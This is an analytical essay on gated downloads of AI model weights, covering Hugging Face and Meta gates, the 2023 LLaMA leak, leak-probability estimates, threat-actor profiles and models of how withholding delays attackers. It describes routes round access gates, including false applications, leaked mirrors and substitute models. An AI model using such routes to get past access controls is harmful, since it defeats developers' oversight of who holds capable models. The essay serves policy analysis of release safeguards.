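# Which actors gated downloads of AI model weights screen out

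## What a gated download checks and the adversary it assumes

A gated download is a set of AI model files that a developer gives only to people who accept terms, provide some information about themselves or get approval. It is more restrictive than an open download, which anyone can take without asking, and less restrictive than hosted access, where the files stay on the developer's servers and users send in questions and get back answers. Models released as gated downloads include Meta's Llama language models, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and a Harvard pathology laboratory's model that analyses tissue slides.

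Developers gate downloads to learn who uses their work, to keep companies from using a non-commercial licence, or to keep a model away from people who would do harm with it. People disagree about how well gates serve the last purpose. Some think a gate stops only people who were hardly trying. Others think gates slow a model's spread, turn away some misusers, or put promises on record that a court or regulator can use later. Choosing between these views requires knowing what a developer learns about an applicant and what sort of applicant would end up without the model.

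### Why nobody can recall a download

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its job. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model on a private machine with ordinary software, copy it, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), all without the developer's involvement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, treat the loss of control as one of the defining properties of released weights. A developer can work with the sites that distribute a model to stop further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The developer also can't see how people use the model. At most, it can ask cloud providers to watch for certain uses, which doesn't cover people who run the model at home. A developer that hosts its model keeps much more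 control. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a host can still update the safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a user's access, or shut down the whole system after launch.

So a host can revoke a user's access after admitting them by mistake, while a developer who gates a download has only one chance to screen each applicant, when it knows least about them. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, lets a model's author block any user at any time without notice, even after approving them, according to its *Gated models* documentation. The block applies to the online repository, so it keeps the user from downloading the next version of the model but doesn't affect the copy already on their disk.

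### Four kinds of gate

**Accepting terms with an account.** The lightest gate requires a visitor only to log in and click a button. Visitors to *Path Foundation*, a pathology model on Hugging Face, can see the list of files, but to open them they must log in and agree to the terms of use. The site processes the request immediately. Clicking shares the person's username and email address with the model's author, who can later download a report that also includes each user's displayed name, time of request and status. The author can be sure only that someone controlled a Hugging Face account at that time, and takes on trust that the displayed name belongs to the person, that they read the terms and that they mean to keep them.

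**A form with automatic approval.** Hugging Face lets developers add their own questions, which users answer with free text, tick boxes, a date, a country or a choice from a list. The site's sample form asks for a company name, a country, a purpose (research, education or other) and a tick to confirm non-commercial use. Automatic approval is the default, and under it any user gets the files as soon as they submit the form, whatever purpose they state. The form gives the developer more information about users, but the developer doesn't verify it.

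Location is a partial exception. An author can block users in the European Union, and Hugging Face enforces the block using the connection's IP address. A test page on Meta's Hugging Face account contains a form template with a field that records the connection's location alongside the country the applicant declares. A developer can compare the two, although the connection's location gives little information about the person.

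On Hugging Face, a model's author can choose manual approval, which puts requests on a pending list for the author to accept or reject. Rejected users cannot ask again. The best-known case is Llama. Meta asks applicants for their legal first and last name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title on its *Request Access to Llama Models* form. On the download page for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, Meta warns that applicants who complete the form badly may be denied access to this model and others, and that they cannot edit the form afterwards. Meta's developer guide to its *Hugging Face* downloads says that review can take up to a few days, after which applicants receive an email.

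A person reviewing these forms can check whether the answers are consistent, notice a missing surname, or look up a company. But the form collects no documents to support the answers, so a consistent false answer looks the same as a true one. Requests under "manual" approval may also be decided without a person reading them, because Hugging Face lets developers accept and reject requests by script. It gives the first release of Llama 2 as an example of a developer taking requests on its own website. Manual approval therefore shows an outsider only that the developer controls the decision.

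The strictest gates in common use require evidence that an institution vouches for the applicant. For its tissue-slide model, the Harvard group MahmoodLab requires the main email address on the applicant's Hugging Face account to be institutional, and denies requests from personal addresses such as Gmail (*Model Card for UNI*). The account holder has to confirm the address, so the developer does verify that the applicant controls a mailbox at a recognised organisation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form asks for an organisational email address, the name and country of a non-commercial organisation, and a public web page showing that the organisation exists. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days.

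For both gates, "proof of identity" in practice means a work email address and an employer with a website. Neither requires a passport or any other identity document, and both take the applicant's stated purpose on trust. MahmoodLab has applicants attest that their affiliation and research use are correct, and its published grounds for refusal are mostly clerical: an abbreviated name, an affiliation not spelled out, an unfamiliar email domain, or too thin a description of the research. A careful applicant with bad intentions and a university post would not be refused on any of these grounds.

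Google puts an identifier unique to the form submission in each file of AlphaFold 3 weights and keeps a record of it to investigate breaches of the terms. If an unauthorized copy turns up, the identifier may lead back to the original recipient. This may deter recipients from sharing the weights, but it doesn't affect who gets approved.

### How common gating is

Gated models account for a small share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Trained annotators checked by hand the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that covered about half of all downloads. In 2025, models that require users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of downloads, and models that also require them to share information made up another 1.2%. The combined share was about 3.6%, up from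 practically nothing in 2022.

The authors describe gating as on the rise, which is true when 2025 is compared with all earlier years combined. The more recent trend is less clear. Models with conditions to accept made up 1.0% of downloads in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, so their share fell in the last year of the data.

These figures don't show how many downloads a person reviewed, because the annotators recorded whether a model had a gate and what it asked for, but not whether approval was automatic or manual. The percentages also count only successful downloads. They leave out people who saw the form and closed the page, so if gates put people off, the share of downloads that came from gated models understates the share of attempts that ran into a gate.

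Repackaging makes the count even harder to interpret. Groups that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the same data. One converted version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model received 1.0% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A new repository on Hugging Face has no gate unless its owner turns one on, so someone searching for a gated model may also find an ungated copy.

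Users often bring up gates, even though gates affect only a few per cent of downloads. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of user discussions on Hugging Face, found 85 mentions of access permission, mostly from people asking for access. Questions about calling a model from code came up 61 times, and problems with deploying one came up 60 times.

### Refused, without a copy, without the capability

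To screen someone out is to make a person who would otherwise have used a capability go without it, permanently or for a stated period. This definition deliberately excludes people who would never have used the model and people who were turned away but got the same capability elsewhere. Discussions of gating often conflate three events that can each happen without the others.

*Being refused* means that the developer says no. In one anecdote, from a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user was approved for the model on Meta's website but refused the same weights on Hugging Face. A reply attributed the difference to Meta's staff deciding each request by hand, and added that other models were available if one looked.

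*Failing to get a copy* means that the weights never reach the person's machine, whether or not the developer refused a request. For example, someone might see a form asking for their date of birth, decide it isn't worth the time, and leave. The access report lists only people who sent a request, so a developer that measures its gate's effect by counting rejections misses everyone who was put off by the form, who may be the largest group.

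*Failing to get the capability* means that the person cannot do what they wanted the model for. A refused applicant who finds a substitute, another model good enough for the job, has the capability without getting a copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run large and powerful models, which is a barrier even for people entitled to the file. If they download a copy and cannot run it, they lack the capability because of their hardware, not the gate.

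Only the third event counts as screening out, and only if the gate caused it. Developers can observe refusals and partly infer who got a copy, but almost no one can see whether a refused person went without the capability. That is why much of the argument about gates rests on reasoning about types of people.

### The person a gate would stop

Developers seldom say which adversaries they have in mind. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers, covering cyberattacks and biological and similar weapons. Some descriptions were fairly exact. Magic, a coding start-up, described a computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others were labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described nobody in either domain. Major developers of downloadable models,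 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions, according to Zhang, although they have the least control over their models after release.

With no stated adversary, one has to work backwards from the checks. A gate screens out a person of whom four things are true.

Gating assumes that the adversary needs this particular model, which is often false for general language models. OpenAI tested its downloadable gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025 and found, as Zhang recounts, that it came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical troubleshooting in biology. Downloadable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, so someone who wanted that kind of help had several models to choose from. Meta widened the choice in August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (weights), under a permissive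 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). The assumption is more plausible for a specialised scientific model in the months before anyone has built an equivalent.

A gated download assumes that the adversary must get the weights from the official source. But many companies may offer official access. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM, Oracle and several others as firms that host and distribute Llama. Each has its own sign-up process, and some will run the model for a customer who never handles the weights. There are also unofficial sources.

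A gated download assumes that the people it is meant to stop cannot give acceptable answers. An automatic gate accepts every answer, so the assumption fails there for anyone willing to fill in the form. A gate that checks for an institutional affiliation is a real obstacle only to people who lack one. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who is trained in microbiology and works alone, with less than $1,000 to spend and little experience of AI, but who has a place in a university laboratory. He is among the most worrying adversaries, and he could answer the AlphaFold 3 form truthfully while leaving out his intent to cause harm.

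Gating keeps model weights from an adversary only if they know nobody who will pass on a copy. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers move in the same circles and share things, and a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user has lent out a login or sent the weights to a colleague. Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but the weights were circulating publicly within days of its release in early 2023. Solaiman still thinks gates create barriers to sharing.

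Honest institutions respect those barriers. Boston University tells researchers on its shared computing cluster to request their own copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights and warns them that its staff cannot intervene if Google rejects a request. The fourth assumption is safer when fewer people hold the file and each has more to lose, so it is safer for a model with a few hundred recipients at named laboratories than for one with a few hundred thousand recipients.

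If any one assumption fails, a person who notices and acts on it can get through. This takes some skill and persistence, and people differ greatly in both.

### Casual users, hobbyists, criminal groups and states

Four kinds of actor recur in arguments about gating. A *casual user* gives up if a download requires a form, an account or a wait. A *hobbyist* runs and modifies models for pleasure or curiosity, mostly harmlessly, and sees a gated repository as a puzzle or an annoyance. A *criminal group* wants money and sees a model as one tool among several. A *state* here means an intelligence service, a military or a laboratory working for one. The last three can all be determined actors, meaning that they look for another route when refused.

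Zhang's taxonomy compares actors by scoring them on six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has four or five tiers with observable boundaries. The money tiers, for instance, come from the recorded costs of past attacks, checked against the prices of laboratory equipment and computing. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost under $50,000.

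In the table below, the column for criminal groups follows Zhang's sample profile of a gang of five. The other columns are illustrative ratings on the same scale and are not based on surveys of casual users, hobbyists or agencies.

| | Casual user | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Basic: writes prompts in existing apps | Intermediate to expert: runs models at home, sometimes retrains them | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert or above: alters weights, may develop new methods |
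| Knowledge of the harmful domain | Little or none | Varies with the person | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Deep, with practical experience |
| Organisation | One person | One person or a loose online circle | A few people with an informal leader | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available devices and services | The same, perhaps with a good graphics card | Dedicated tools and servers | Large permanent facilities |
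| Money | Under $1,000 | Under $50,000, usually far less | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Patience | Under a day | Weeks to many months | A day to a week | Six months or more |

The bottom row deserves more attention than it usually gets. A review of a few days, such as Meta's, outlasts the whole time horizon of a casual user. It could use up half the horizon of Zhang's gang, which wants a quick payoff, and it would hardly register with a hobbyist who has been tinkering since spring or with a state. Money seems to matter less, since none of the gates described above charges anything. (Hugging Face mentions that authors can make access conditional on payment, though for revenue.)

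Criminal groups vary more than one column can show. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a large ransomware organisation, in the tier from $1 million to $10 million, well above the gang of five. States vary too. The RAND Corporation has graded the attackers who might steal a model's weights from a developer's own servers, from amateurs up to top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Its second tier, as Zhang summarises it, is one skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A state may need the capabilities of the highest tiers to break into a well-defended company, but not to get a file that the company has already sent to thousands of approved strangers.

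Ordering actors by how dangerous they are, as this taxonomy does, is a poor guide to how many of them a gate will turn away. Zhang measures what an actor can do, in order to design tests of dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyber offence. Whether an actor gets through a gate depends mostly on who vouches for them and whom they know. The taxonomy covers these only indirectly, for example where the second tier of infrastructure includes access through an institutional role. The graduate researcher can therefore get through the strictest gate more easily than the gang of five, despite having less money and less skill with AI.

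### Four routes to the capability

An actor who meets a gate can apply truthfully, apply falsely, find an ungated copy, or use a substitute. Each route has a cost to the actor in money, effort, waiting and exposure, and for some actors a route is simply closed. If *v* is what the capability is worth to the actor and *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the costs of the four routes, then the actor goes without only when

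min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄) > *v*.

Making one way of getting the weights harder achieves nothing while another stays easy. The formula also applies to casual users, because *v* is so small for them that an unwelcome form is enough to deter them if they don't know the alternatives.

**A truthful application** requires an identity the developer will accept and, at the strictest gates, an affiliation with a recognised institution. It takes minutes at an automatic gate and days at a manual one. The applicant also gives up anonymity, which is no burden to an honest researcher but a considerable one to somebody planning a crime, even where approval is certain.

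**A false application** requires someone willing to lie on the record, with answers that pass whatever checks are made. At an automatic gate, nobody checks the answers. Manual reviewers look for plausibility, so the liar needs some idea of what a normal applicant looks like. If the developer requires an institutional email address, the applicant must control one. This gives an advantage to organisations that can present a real institution of their own, and states have many. A false application is riskier than an honest one because the false statement may have legal consequences if anyone traces it.

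Getting an ungated copy takes contacts, or enough familiarity with the places where people share models to find one. It also takes some judgement, because the recipient has no official assurance that the file is complete and unaltered. Someone embedded in a community of enthusiasts can meet these requirements with almost no effort, but an outsider may not know that such copies exist. Developers influence this route only indirectly, by making recipients promise not to share and by marking each file as Google does.

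**Using a substitute** requires knowing which other models would serve and sometimes having the skill to adapt one. Adaptation costs vary widely. Zhang estimates about $40,000 for a single high-end Nvidia processor, $50,000 to $1 million for a dedicated fine-tuning cluster, and more than $1 million for large-scale fine-tuning for malicious purposes. Many purposes don't require anything this elaborate. An actor can also use a different model through a hosted service if they accept that the host may monitor them and may cut them off.

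Unless somebody else hosts the model, an actor who takes any of these routes still needs hardware that can run it. For the largest models, that requirement rules out most individuals with or without a gate. For smaller models, it no longer rules out many. According to Verdict, Meta says that Muse Glimmer runs on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics card. The developer of a gated model can't control the last route, using a substitute model, because how hard it is depends on what other developers release. An actor screened out by a gate one month may find a good enough substitute the next.

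## The view that a gate stops only casual users

The simplest argument against gating is that people who would rather not apply for the weights can nearly always find an ungated copy, so the gate stops only those who don't look for one.

### One copy is enough

A copy of a weights file holds the same numbers as the developer's original and performs exactly as well, so an unofficial source is as useful as the official one, however many times the file has been copied. One careless or defiant recipient can supply everyone else, even if the developer approved ten thousand people and the other 9,999 kept their word.

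A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and can at most get hosting sites to take the model down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, calls such removal "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". But it adds that "motivated actors can still obtain copies" if somebody has uploaded the model elsewhere or kept it on a disk. This gives the argument its last premise, that determined actors will look for those copies.

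The passage is about removal, though, so applying it to gates requires an inference. When a site removes a model, the official source is gone and everyone has to find a copy elsewhere. A gate leaves the official source open to anyone who will fill in the form, so it is a smaller obstacle than removal for people the developer would approve. It may also be a larger obstacle in one way, because a gate operates from the first day, while removal usually comes after copies have spread. Bengio and colleagues give no figures for how many casual users give up.

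Solaiman thinks gating is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" but still a barrier to sharing. The barrier affects people who might pass the weights on, but does little to stop someone from downloading a copy that has already been shared. Solaiman's example of a failed restriction is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing its weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

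### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) limited access to academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. Meta would decide on each application separately. It licensed the models for non-commercial research, which it said was partly to prevent misuse.

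A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the file with each other, so no central server has to hold it. The link spread quickly, and according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add the link.

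The most detailed account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, and it rests on his word alone. He told a reporter on 6 March that the torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. Meta had issued the link to the person who leaked the models, who had apparently left it in by accident. Presser used it to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and he was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour.

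He told everyone, and Meta cut the link off within two hours. Ninety minutes after starting on a replacement, he had put all the files on a Cloudflare storage service and changed his download script to fetch them from there. The service doesn't charge for outgoing data, which would normally cost thousands of dollars for a popular model. His announcement had drawn more than 140,000 views by the time he spoke to the reporter, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

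Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. But it did send takedown requests. GitHub applied one of them, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, to Presser's script and its copies, 403 repositories in all. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, free of charge. By its own count, it had by then received more than 100,000 requests for the first version.

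Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. He had a point about who holds back, since some researchers consulted Meta and the users of Presser's script did not. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news account of the episode, reports that the Stanford researchers who had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, were withholding its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

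### What people did with it

Most of the known early users were enthusiasts. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions one who ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that Presser said cost about $2 an hour to rent. Simon Willison, a computer scientist, got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the same version into a chatbot on Discord, a chat service, where users prompted it into producing hate speech. Ortega said that his download was legitimate. If so, one of the first reported abuses of LLaMA used a copy obtained through the gate rather than the leak.

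Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the misuse they knew of (U.S. Senate, 2023). People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford had taken down its public Alpaca chatbot after it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators also pointed out that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The rest of the letter is about what might happen. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" that spammers and cybercriminals would adopt the model.

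That same month, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* recorded allegations that people were building chatbots on LLaMA for violent and illegal sexual role-play. Online tutorials for "uncensored" chatbots featured a LLaMA derivative, GPT-4 x Alpaca, and a Meta spokeswoman said that someone had obtained and published it outside the approval process. This is about the closest the record of those months comes to linking an objectionable use to the gate's failure. Neither the senators nor the database entry named a fraud campaign, a piece of malware or a propaganda operation that ran on leaked weights.

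Days after the leak, *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, had argued that people should lower their estimate of the risk if reports of malicious use stayed absent for a few more months. Slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been open downloads for years, and the post identified no documented malicious use of them apart from one research study. It attributed this to the fact that the hard part of spam or disinformation is finding people who will fall for it, not producing the text.

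That prediction held up fairly well in the short run, judging by the evidence the senators could find in June. But misuse on a private machine leaves no log for anyone to read. The newsletter argued that large-scale misuse would be noticed anyway, because software for detecting machine-written text works better on many messages than on one. That reasoning applies better to spam than to carefully targeted fraud.

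The leak clearly shows that Meta's gate failed to contain its model's weights, but it is much weaker evidence that determined misusers gained a capability they would otherwise have lacked. Some of them could have used GPT-J, and some may have had no use for either model.

### How many recipients it takes

Suppose a developer approves *n* people, and each of them, independently of the others, has a probability *p* of making a copy public. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is therefore

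1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table works this out for three values of *p*. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often approved recipients leak.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients | 100,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

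The chance of a leak depends roughly on the product *np*, the number of leakers the developer should expect. When *np* is 0.1, the chance is about 10%, and when it is 10, a leak is close to certain. With *p* at 0.1%, a leak becomes more likely than not at around 690 recipients. Making each recipient a tenth as likely to leak offsets only a tenfold increase in their number.

The leak rate depends on how many researchers Meta had approved. The senators asked for that number, but Zuckerberg declined to comment on their letter, according to VentureBeat. According to AI as Normal Technology, thousands of people probably had access by the time of the leak. If there were 2,000 recipients, one leaker would be a rate of 0.05%. The true rate for gated models in general is probably lower, because this estimate uses a single release that is famous because it leaked, and releases that don't leak don't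 make the news.

The formula also leaves out time. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, a gate with 100 recipients has a 10% chance of a leak in its first year and about a 39% chance over five years.

### Recipients are not independent

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that recipients leak independently of one another. Whether people leak depends partly on things they have in common, such as how much outsiders want the model and whether the research community thinks the restriction is fair. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one nobody cares to leak, with *p* at zero, or a coveted one, with *p* at 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak with 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 43%. With 10,000 it falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because half the time none of the recipients wants to leak the model.

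This is somewhat reassuring, but only for developers of obscure models. LLaMA was in great demand. Explaining the leak to a colleague, one of the newsletter's writers said that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that many are also angry at being denied them. A strict gate lowers *n* but makes more people feel this way, and one of those people may have a friend with a copy.

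Recipients also aren't a random sample of researchers. Someone can apply for a model intending to leak it, and a gate that approves nearly everybody will let such people in. The value of *p* may therefore be higher at an easy gate than at a strict one, which would make the contrast between the two greater than the table shows.

Tracing ought to lower *p*, because a recipient who has given a real name and knows that the file or link identifies them has a reason not to post it. Meta seems to have been able to trace recipients this way in 2023. Presser thought the company could match the personal download link in the torrent to its list, and that the leaker was probably an approved applicant rather than an employee. The link was there by accident, so the leaker may not have thought about tracing, and tracing can't deter people who don't know about it or don't think of it. By contrast, recipients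 of AlphaFold 3, whose gate may have held, can read in advance that each file carries an identifier.

There is some evidence that small groups with a lot to lose keep weights private. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Yet the leading companies' models are expensive, more capable on average than downloadable ones, and attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to governments. Many employees must have some access to the weights, and none is publicly known to have taken them. Thefts that went unnoticed or unadmitted wouldn't appear in that record, though, and people who download weights for free don't have the salaries and contracts that employees would risk by leaking them.

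### From a leaked copy to a usable one

To use a copy of a model, a person has to find it, trust it and get it to run. The one-copy argument, that anyone determined can use a model once a copy exists, gives little attention to these steps. All three were difficult in LLaMA's first days. The torrent was slow, and files from strangers on 4chan might have been incomplete or tampered with. Once people got the model running, the general opinion on Twitter was that it was bad.

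Presser traced the poor results to the default settings in Meta's own code. Randomness was set too high and nothing discouraged repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. He changed the settings one by one and found the output close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3. He said most people would not have known to do this. Even then, LLaMA only continued text and did not answer questions as ChatGPT did, so users had to phrase their requests as the beginning of the answer they wanted.

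These problems could have kept out a criminal with little technical skill for some time, but volunteers solved many of them within days, and everyone who came later could use their fixes. Thousands of people avoided a 16-hour wait by using one person's mirror, and anyone could copy the better settings that one user had shared. CyberScoop still thought that adapting LLaMA to harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill, but that people could easily use the unmodified model for spam and disinformation.

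The argument therefore depends on wide demand for the model as well as a leaked copy. LLaMA was in demand because many hobbyists wanted a language model of their own. A leaked model that predicts the behaviour of an unusual class of proteins, for example, might sit on an obscure server for months, with no mirrors, no repaired settings and no guide for beginners. A determined actor who knew it existed might still get it, but would have to do the work that Presser and others did for LLaMA's users, and would need to know enough to tell a damaged file from a good one.

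When a recipient gives a copy to a friend instead of posting it, the weights don't reach a crowd. This private sharing is surely more common than public leaking, because it is easier to do and harder to trace, but members of a fraud ring probably don't know anyone who has the weights.

### Small gates and mass gates

Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the week after Llama 2 came out. If Meta had granted them all, keeping the chance of a public leak to 10% would have required each recipient's chance of leaking to be below one in 1.4 million. No form or licence makes people that reliable, and a model with so many users also has enough people to make a leaked file easy to use. For a mass gate on a popular model, the view that gates stop only casual users is very probably right about who can get the weights.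 A developer deciding whether such a model is safe to release should assume that determined actors will have it, and test it on that basis.

With 300 recipients at named institutions, the chance of a leak is about 26% if each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, and about 3% if each has a 0.01% chance. The developer can help lower the risk by choosing recipients with something to lose and telling them that each copy is traceable. Even a 3% chance is too high to rely on the gate if a single leak would be catastrophic, especially as the risk builds up over the years. But a leak is not inevitable at either rate, so the one-copy argument, which depends on a leak being inevitable, does not hold for this kind of gate.

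Even a mass gate may stop many casual users. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and some of the people who would misuse one on a whim must be just as unwilling to hunt for a copy. These people matter little to someone worried about a biological weapon, but more to someone worried about harassment or fake sexual images, where a person acting on impulse can do real harm.

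## The view that a gate buys time

A gate that eventually fails can still be useful if it holds long enough for people to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, giving only approved people access for a few months could let them fix many of those flaws before anyone else can use the model to find them. On this view, a leak does serious damage only if it happens before people have had time to prepare.

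Defenders already get some time without any gate, because the best models are available only as hosted services and equally capable open downloads come later. The British government's AI Security Institute calls this interval a "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can also delay a release on purpose. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence.

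Unlike most gates, Z.ai's delay had a fixed end. But the case for either depends on two claims, that people who would do harm have to wait and that people who would prevent harm get something done during the wait.

### Whom withholding delays

Shutting someone out hinders them little if they can quickly find another AI model that will do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model on this idea, with three groups of actors. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the means to pursue a substitute. Defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that would use the AI model for protection. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who use whatever is easy to get.

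If the developer withholds the model, actor *i* waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that substitutes turn up at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so the average wait is 1/λᵢ years and the probability that the actor is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λᵢ*t*). If an actor has several independent routes, such as theft, a leak, a rival's release or distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs), their rates add up to λᵢ. Closing a route that supplies half of the total rate doubles the average wait, while closing one that supplies a tenth lengthens it by about 11%.

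Now suppose that the developer releases the weights openly instead, and that having them is worth *q* to the actor. Everybody has the capability from the first day. Under withholding, the actor would have had it by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*). The difference, which is what release adds to the actor's expected capability at time *t*, is

*q* · e^(−λᵢ*t*).

The same number measures how much withholding still denies the actor at that date.

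Commey's illustrative rates (λ) are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1), release adds about 0.39 to what a sophisticated adversary can do after one year and about 0.50 to what a defender can do. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero, so release adds nearly 1. After three years, the figure falls to 0.06 for adversaries and 0.12 for defenders but hardly changes for opportunists.

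At these rates, withholding the weights delays opportunists the longest and delays the adversaries a developer probably fears most the least. Defenders outside the gate wait longer than those adversaries do. Different rates can change this order. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. If adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much out of the model, release can still add more to the adversaries.

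The near-total delay for opportunists is the figure here that most favours gates, but it is also the most open to doubt, because it assumes that they have no other route. Someone who wants abusive text or help with a phishing email can use dozens of open models. For that person λ is high, and a gate on one more model does not delay them. The assumption fits better when the gated model can do something that no open model can.

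### What the model recommends

Commey goes on to compare four policies by their total benefits and harms:

- controlled access, which covers both hosted services and gated downloads;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- immediate open release with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- immediate open release with minimal restrictions.

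Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, none of which comes from data. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defenders' window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations he chose to try, not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when he widened the ranges of the inputs and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

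How the shares vary is more informative than their size. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. How quickly adversaries found substitutes mattered less, with controlled access winning 25.3% of cases where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest. So if the model is roughly right, the number of opportunists kept out is a much better argument for withholding weights than the delay to capable adversaries.

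Commey groups gated downloads with hosted services under controlled access. Part of that category's score comes from a host's ability to monitor users and cut them off, so gated downloads alone probably deserve a lower score.

### When defenders get a head start

Selected defenders gain nothing from early access until they have turned it into protection. They have to find flaws, write fixes, test them and get people to install them. Commey calls the rate at which they finish μ. They get a head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ. The probability of that is

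μ / (μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)),

where λ_S is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the window closes.

A long window can still be almost useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5), while adversaries take three months to find a substitute (λ_S = 4). A one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and never releasing the model to the public would barely raise that figure, to 11.1%. Commey chose these numbers to make the point. Under his baseline rates, where defenders need about five months, a one-year window has a 70% chance of success.

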